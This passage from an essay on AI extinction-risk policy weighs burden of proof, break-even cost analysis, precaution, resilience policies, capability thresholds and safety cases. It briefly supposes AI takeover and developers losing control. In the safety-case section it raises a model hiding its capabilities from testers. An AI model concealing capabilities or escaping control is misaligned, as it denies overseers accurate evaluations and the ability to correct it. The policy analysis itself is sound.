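The case for government spending is the least like a mugging. It doesn't depend on counting future generations, and a low enough estimate of the risk, or of what the money can achieve, would defeat it. Its supporters may have no good grounds for their 1% risk estimate. If the true risk is far lower, the government will waste its money, as a town would if it built a flood barrier because of a bad forecast.

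## What should be decided when no probability can be agreed?

A government that relies on a bad forecast to stop people from building or releasing AI systems can restrict their freedom as well as waste their taxes. Many critics of p(doom) worry more about the loss of freedom.

### Who has to prove their case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government, unlike someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby, must explain its probabilities, because it has to justify its use of power to the people it affects. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would hurt people and companies who stand to benefit from these models, and the government could defend it to them only with a probability that nobody can justify. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden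 of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argues that requiring a licence to develop AI might cost no more than funding research into defences, but only the licence limits what people may do, and it is unclear how to put a price on that limit. The paper says that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the government's reasons were unconvincing to anyone who didn't already share the bill's assumptions.

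In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of a harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who wouldn't directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process, for example by emergency order. They accept that precaution can be right, but think a policy needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

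Their point about responsibility works well for misuse. If a terrorist uses an AI model to plan an attack, the company that made the model is at most indirectly responsible. The point works less well if a company loses control of its own AI, because the company built the system that did the damage. States stop people from storing explosives in their cellars before anything blows up, because the neighbours never agreed to the risk. A reasonable person can object to being put in danger as well as to being restricted. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because everyone accepts that explosives can blow up, while people disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

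*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal case for putting the burden of proof on developers. It cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice in New Zealand's attempt to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. He reasoned that whoever threatens irreversible damage should have to show that their activity is safe, because they may hold most of the information about it. AI companies also know more about their systems than outsiders do. The paper also argues that governments should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms, including any threat to humanity's existence, a standard that few useful technologies could have met.

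### Allowing development is also a choice

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that nobody can predict what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that "we should take the plunge". In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replies that "it will be fine" does not follow from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what it would do, and this wouldn't be reassuring.

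Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This is the principle of indifference, whose usual problem is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. A better response, from a discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, is that if we are radically uncertain about how safe AI is, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

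A government can't avoid the decision by waiting for better evidence, because developers will keep working in the meantime. As Price says, doing nothing is one of the options. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that waiting may also make AI harder to restrain later. Once businesses, armies and ordinary people depend on AI, they will notice the drawbacks of a restriction more, and many may want development to continue. The paper suggests that a restriction should ideally let people keep using the systems they already have.

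Restricting AI could also lead to deaths. In a later talk, Jones (2025) asked what one-off risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. If doubling someone's income always improves her life by the same amount, the answer is up to 33%. If each doubling matters less as she gets richer, the answer falls to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the acceptable risk in this second case rises to about 25%. Jones reasons that it makes no difference to a person whether cancer or AI kills her. This leaves out future generations, who would lose their chance to exist only if AI killed everyone.

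### How much must a restriction achieve?

Suppose governments are considering a restriction on AI development that would cost 1% of a year's world output. The International Monetary Fund projected world output of $123.6 trillion for 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so the restriction would cost about $1.24 trillion.

Break-even analysis avoids asking for the probability of doom. It asks how much the restriction would have to reduce that probability to be worth its cost. If L is the loss from the catastrophe, C is the cost of the restriction and Δp is the reduction in probability, governments should act if

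Δp × L > C.

Let the catastrophe be the death of everyone now alive, and ignore future generations. Jones uses the American figure of $10 million for a life, which is about 118 times the country's annual output per person. If the same multiple applies everywhere, everyone's death is as bad as losing 118 years of world output. The restriction is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than

0.01 / 118 ≈ 0.000085,

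or about 1 in 12,000. Other ways of valuing lives give different answers:

| Value of a life | Loss if everyone dies | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 65,000 |
| 118 times world output per person (about $1.8 million) | $14.6 quadrillion | 1 in 12,000 |
| $5,000, the rough cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities | $40 trillion | 1 in 32 |

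The last row would be right only if governments could otherwise use the whole $1.24 trillion to save lives at $5,000 each. No charity could spend that much so effectively, and most of the cost of a restriction would be lost output rather than money a government could give away.

The lives lost through delay could matter much more than the lost output. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number and the restriction delayed it by a year, 30 million more people would die, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. To save as many lives as the delay would lose, the restriction would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points, which is more than 40 times the 1 in 12,000. The requirement is lower if we count years of life, because many of the 30 million would be old. The estimate also assumes that AI would halve the number of deaths, and nobody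 knows whether it will.

If we leave those deaths aside, 1 in 12,000 sounds easy to achieve. If the superforecasters are right that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the restriction only has to remove about 1/45 of the risk. If the AI experts' median of 3% is right, it has to remove about 1/350.

But the restriction's effect on the risk is as hard to estimate as the risk itself, and people don't even agree on whether the restriction would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make the world more fragile, because many products would share the same flaws and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study safety properly. Suppose someone thinks the restriction will either lower the risk by 1 in 1,000 or raise it by the same amount. If she thinks it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk, the expected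 reduction is 1 in 5,000 and she should support it. At 52%, the expected reduction is 1 in 25,000 and she should oppose it. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether 60% or 52% is the better estimate.

Jones's paper has the same difficulty. He ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how much spending could reduce it, and how quickly. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs, but it was zero in a third of them. He chose the ranges himself and treated every value within them as equally likely, because there are no data on how well such spending works.

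Break-even analysis can still rule out bad objections. Someone who opposes the restriction because extinction has "only" a 1% chance needs to explain why the restriction wouldn't remove even a hundredth of that risk, or why it would cost much more than 1% of output.

### A low bar for taking warnings seriously

Price, building on joint work with Matthew Connolly, holds that the bigger a potential disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking a warning about it seriously. He sums up this principle as "big bang, low bar".

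Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks AI is like the emergency room, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger. He criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". He says its editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss leading scientists' concerns with the certainty that such high stakes require.

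Investigating a warning can require much less evidence than acting on it. Emergency doctors start with simple tests when a patient has chest pain, and need much better evidence before they operate. Suppose a research programme to find out whether the danger is real costs $1 billion. If a life is valued at 118 times world output per person, the programme is worthwhile when it has more than about a 1 in 15 million chance of preventing extinction. The restriction costs more than a thousand times as much, so it must do more than a thousand times as much good to be worthwhile.

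Narayanan and Kapoor compare restricting developers to convicting someone of a crime, while Price compares a warning about AI to chest pain. They can both be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing when governments may restrict people, and Price is discussing when we should investigate. Price's principle gives a good reason to keep studying the risk, but it doesn't show that governments should impose the restriction.

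Price says we should choose which warnings to examine by listening to experts, especially when we don't like what they tell us. He acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides of the debate about AI.

### Preparing for the worst

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. One of them, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of allowing AI development is that everyone dies, and the worst outcome of restricting it is that the world loses 1% of a year's output, maximin favours restricting it.

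But the restriction could also lead to something much worse than losing 1% of output. A pandemic might kill everyone because nobody had an AI system that could design a vaccine in time. Or the restriction might stop only the careful developers, and a reckless one might then build the machine that destroys humanity. Both options now have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Excluding the pandemic as too far-fetched would mean relying on a probability after all.

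The precautionary principle has many versions. Cappelen and colleagues discuss one from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, which tells decision-makers not to choose a policy with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". This version explicitly relies on probability, so someone has to decide which likelihoods are suitable. If the threshold is low enough, the principle can forbid both allowing AI development, because AI might destroy humanity, and restricting it, because concentrating AI in a few hands might lead to a disaster.

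Vredenburgh also points out that some risks build up gradually. Suppose companies release 1,000 AI systems, and each adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator who allows any release with a risk below 1% will approve them all, even though the total risk is almost 10%. The regulator makes the same mistake as an engineer who decides whether to check a dam based on the risk that it fails in a single minute.

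A person who accepts only a range of probabilities can apply maximin by judging each option by its lowest expected value across the range. If her range for doom is 1% to 20% and she thinks the restriction would remove a fixed share of the risk, she will decide as if the risk were 20%, so only the top of her range affects her choice.

A more promising reason for precaution is that extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can lift restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions tend to grow. Techniques for building AI are widely known, and open models are at most months behind the best ones. To prevent most people from using AI with dangerous abilities, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to other companies' models, and perhaps even what researchers may publish. But the historical examples they give are mixed. The US government restricted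 encryption software because it might help criminals, then removed those restrictions after court rulings and changes of policy, but it kept the surveillance powers it gained when terrorists started using dynamite.

### Policies that help either way

Instead of choosing a probability, governments could look for robust policies, which do acceptably well across the whole range of estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are still helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They think most of the best ones increase resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from harm. They list three groups of policies that nobody should regret:

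- protecting institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the ability to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent
- setting up early warning systems, defending against known dangers, requiring reports of accidents and protecting whistleblowers.

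Checking who orders synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for terrorists to build a virus, whether or not they get help from AI.

They also recommend a fourth group of policies, including competition between AI companies and the release of open models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent machine harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who already thinks such a machine is likely will not consider them robust.

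The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the picture of AI behind these recommendations. It predicts that a change within two to ten years will cause a profound jump in what AI can do, and it rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it is right, there may be little time to build up defences, and defences against human criminals may not stop a machine much more capable than any human. This doesn't make whistleblower protection a bad idea, but it suggests that such protection isn't nearly enough.

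Some people use robust policies to argue that nobody needs to prepare for an AI takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version: AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human weaknesses let it, we already have other reasons to correct those weaknesses, and so there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. The paper describes the last step as open to debate. Even if we already plan to correct those weaknesses, we may still need to prepare specifically for a takeover, depending on how severe the threat could be.

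Made-up numbers can illustrate the choice. Suppose the restriction still costs 1% of a year's world output and halves the risk of extinction, while a package of resilience policies costs 0.01% and cuts the risk by a twentieth. The table shows the net benefit of each as a share of a year's world output, again valuing everyone's lives at 118 years of output.

| Risk of extinction with neither policy | Net benefit of restriction | Net benefit of resilience |
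|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.4% | +0.05% |
| 1% | +58% | +6% |
| 10% | +589% | +59% |

The resilience policies are worthwhile in every row, so governments can adopt them now without agreeing on the risk. But if the risk is 1% or 10%, a government that adopts only these policies loses most of the benefit it could have had. Searching for robust policies therefore doesn't settle whether to add the restriction.

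The restriction is also worthwhile for any risk above about 0.02%, which covers a very wide range of estimates. This result depends on the example's assumption that the restriction halves the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it would increase the risk, it is harmful in every row. In this example, the restriction's effect on the risk matters more than whether p(doom) is 1% or 10%.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* takes a similar approach to planning. It considers both a future in which AI is a powerful tool that spreads through fallible institutions and one in which AI becomes hard to control, without requiring policymakers to choose between them first.

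### Capability thresholds and safety cases

In 2026, AI developers' published safety rules rely on capability thresholds, and most don't mention p(doom). A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do and the precautions the developer will take if it can. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels for cyberattacks. A model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and it then needs safeguards before release. It counts as Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and it then needs safeguards during development too. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish how they define and apply such thresholds.

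People with very different estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe can still agree on capability thresholds that trigger specific precautions. One person may put the probability at 1% and another at 30%, but both can accept that a model capable of shutting down a power grid needs strong protection against theft. They can test whether a model has reached that threshold by letting it attack a copy of a real network. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary tests before release a fairly mild intervention, and say that, done well, they could give defenders time to prepare.

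But developers still have to judge probabilities when they apply a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. To rule that out, a company has to decide how small a chance it is willing to ignore. Test results may also be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a model's exam scores don't even show whether it could replace workers, and success against a practice network may be a poor guide to a real attack. Someone also has to decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

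A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs in Britain have to write them, and some AI developers and government researchers want to use them for advanced AI. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recommends, and critics can challenge each step of the argument, which they can't do with a bare percentage.

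Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone create a deadly virus, because experts tried for months to get useful help from it and failed. This assumes that the experts tried hard enough and that the model wasn't hiding what it could do. If there is a 5% chance that the model can help after all, a 10% chance that someone would then use it to release a virus, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the virus would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is

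0.05 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000005,

or 1 in 200,000. More testing can improve the first number, and the history of terrorism gives some guidance about the second. The third is as hard to justify as p(doom).

The developer could leave out the third number and argue only that the model is very unlikely to help anyone release a virus. A regulator would still have to decide how unlikely is enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Those limits are for accidents that kill one person or perhaps hundreds. A regulator who wanted a stricter limit for AI because it might kill everyone would have to judge how likely it is to do so.
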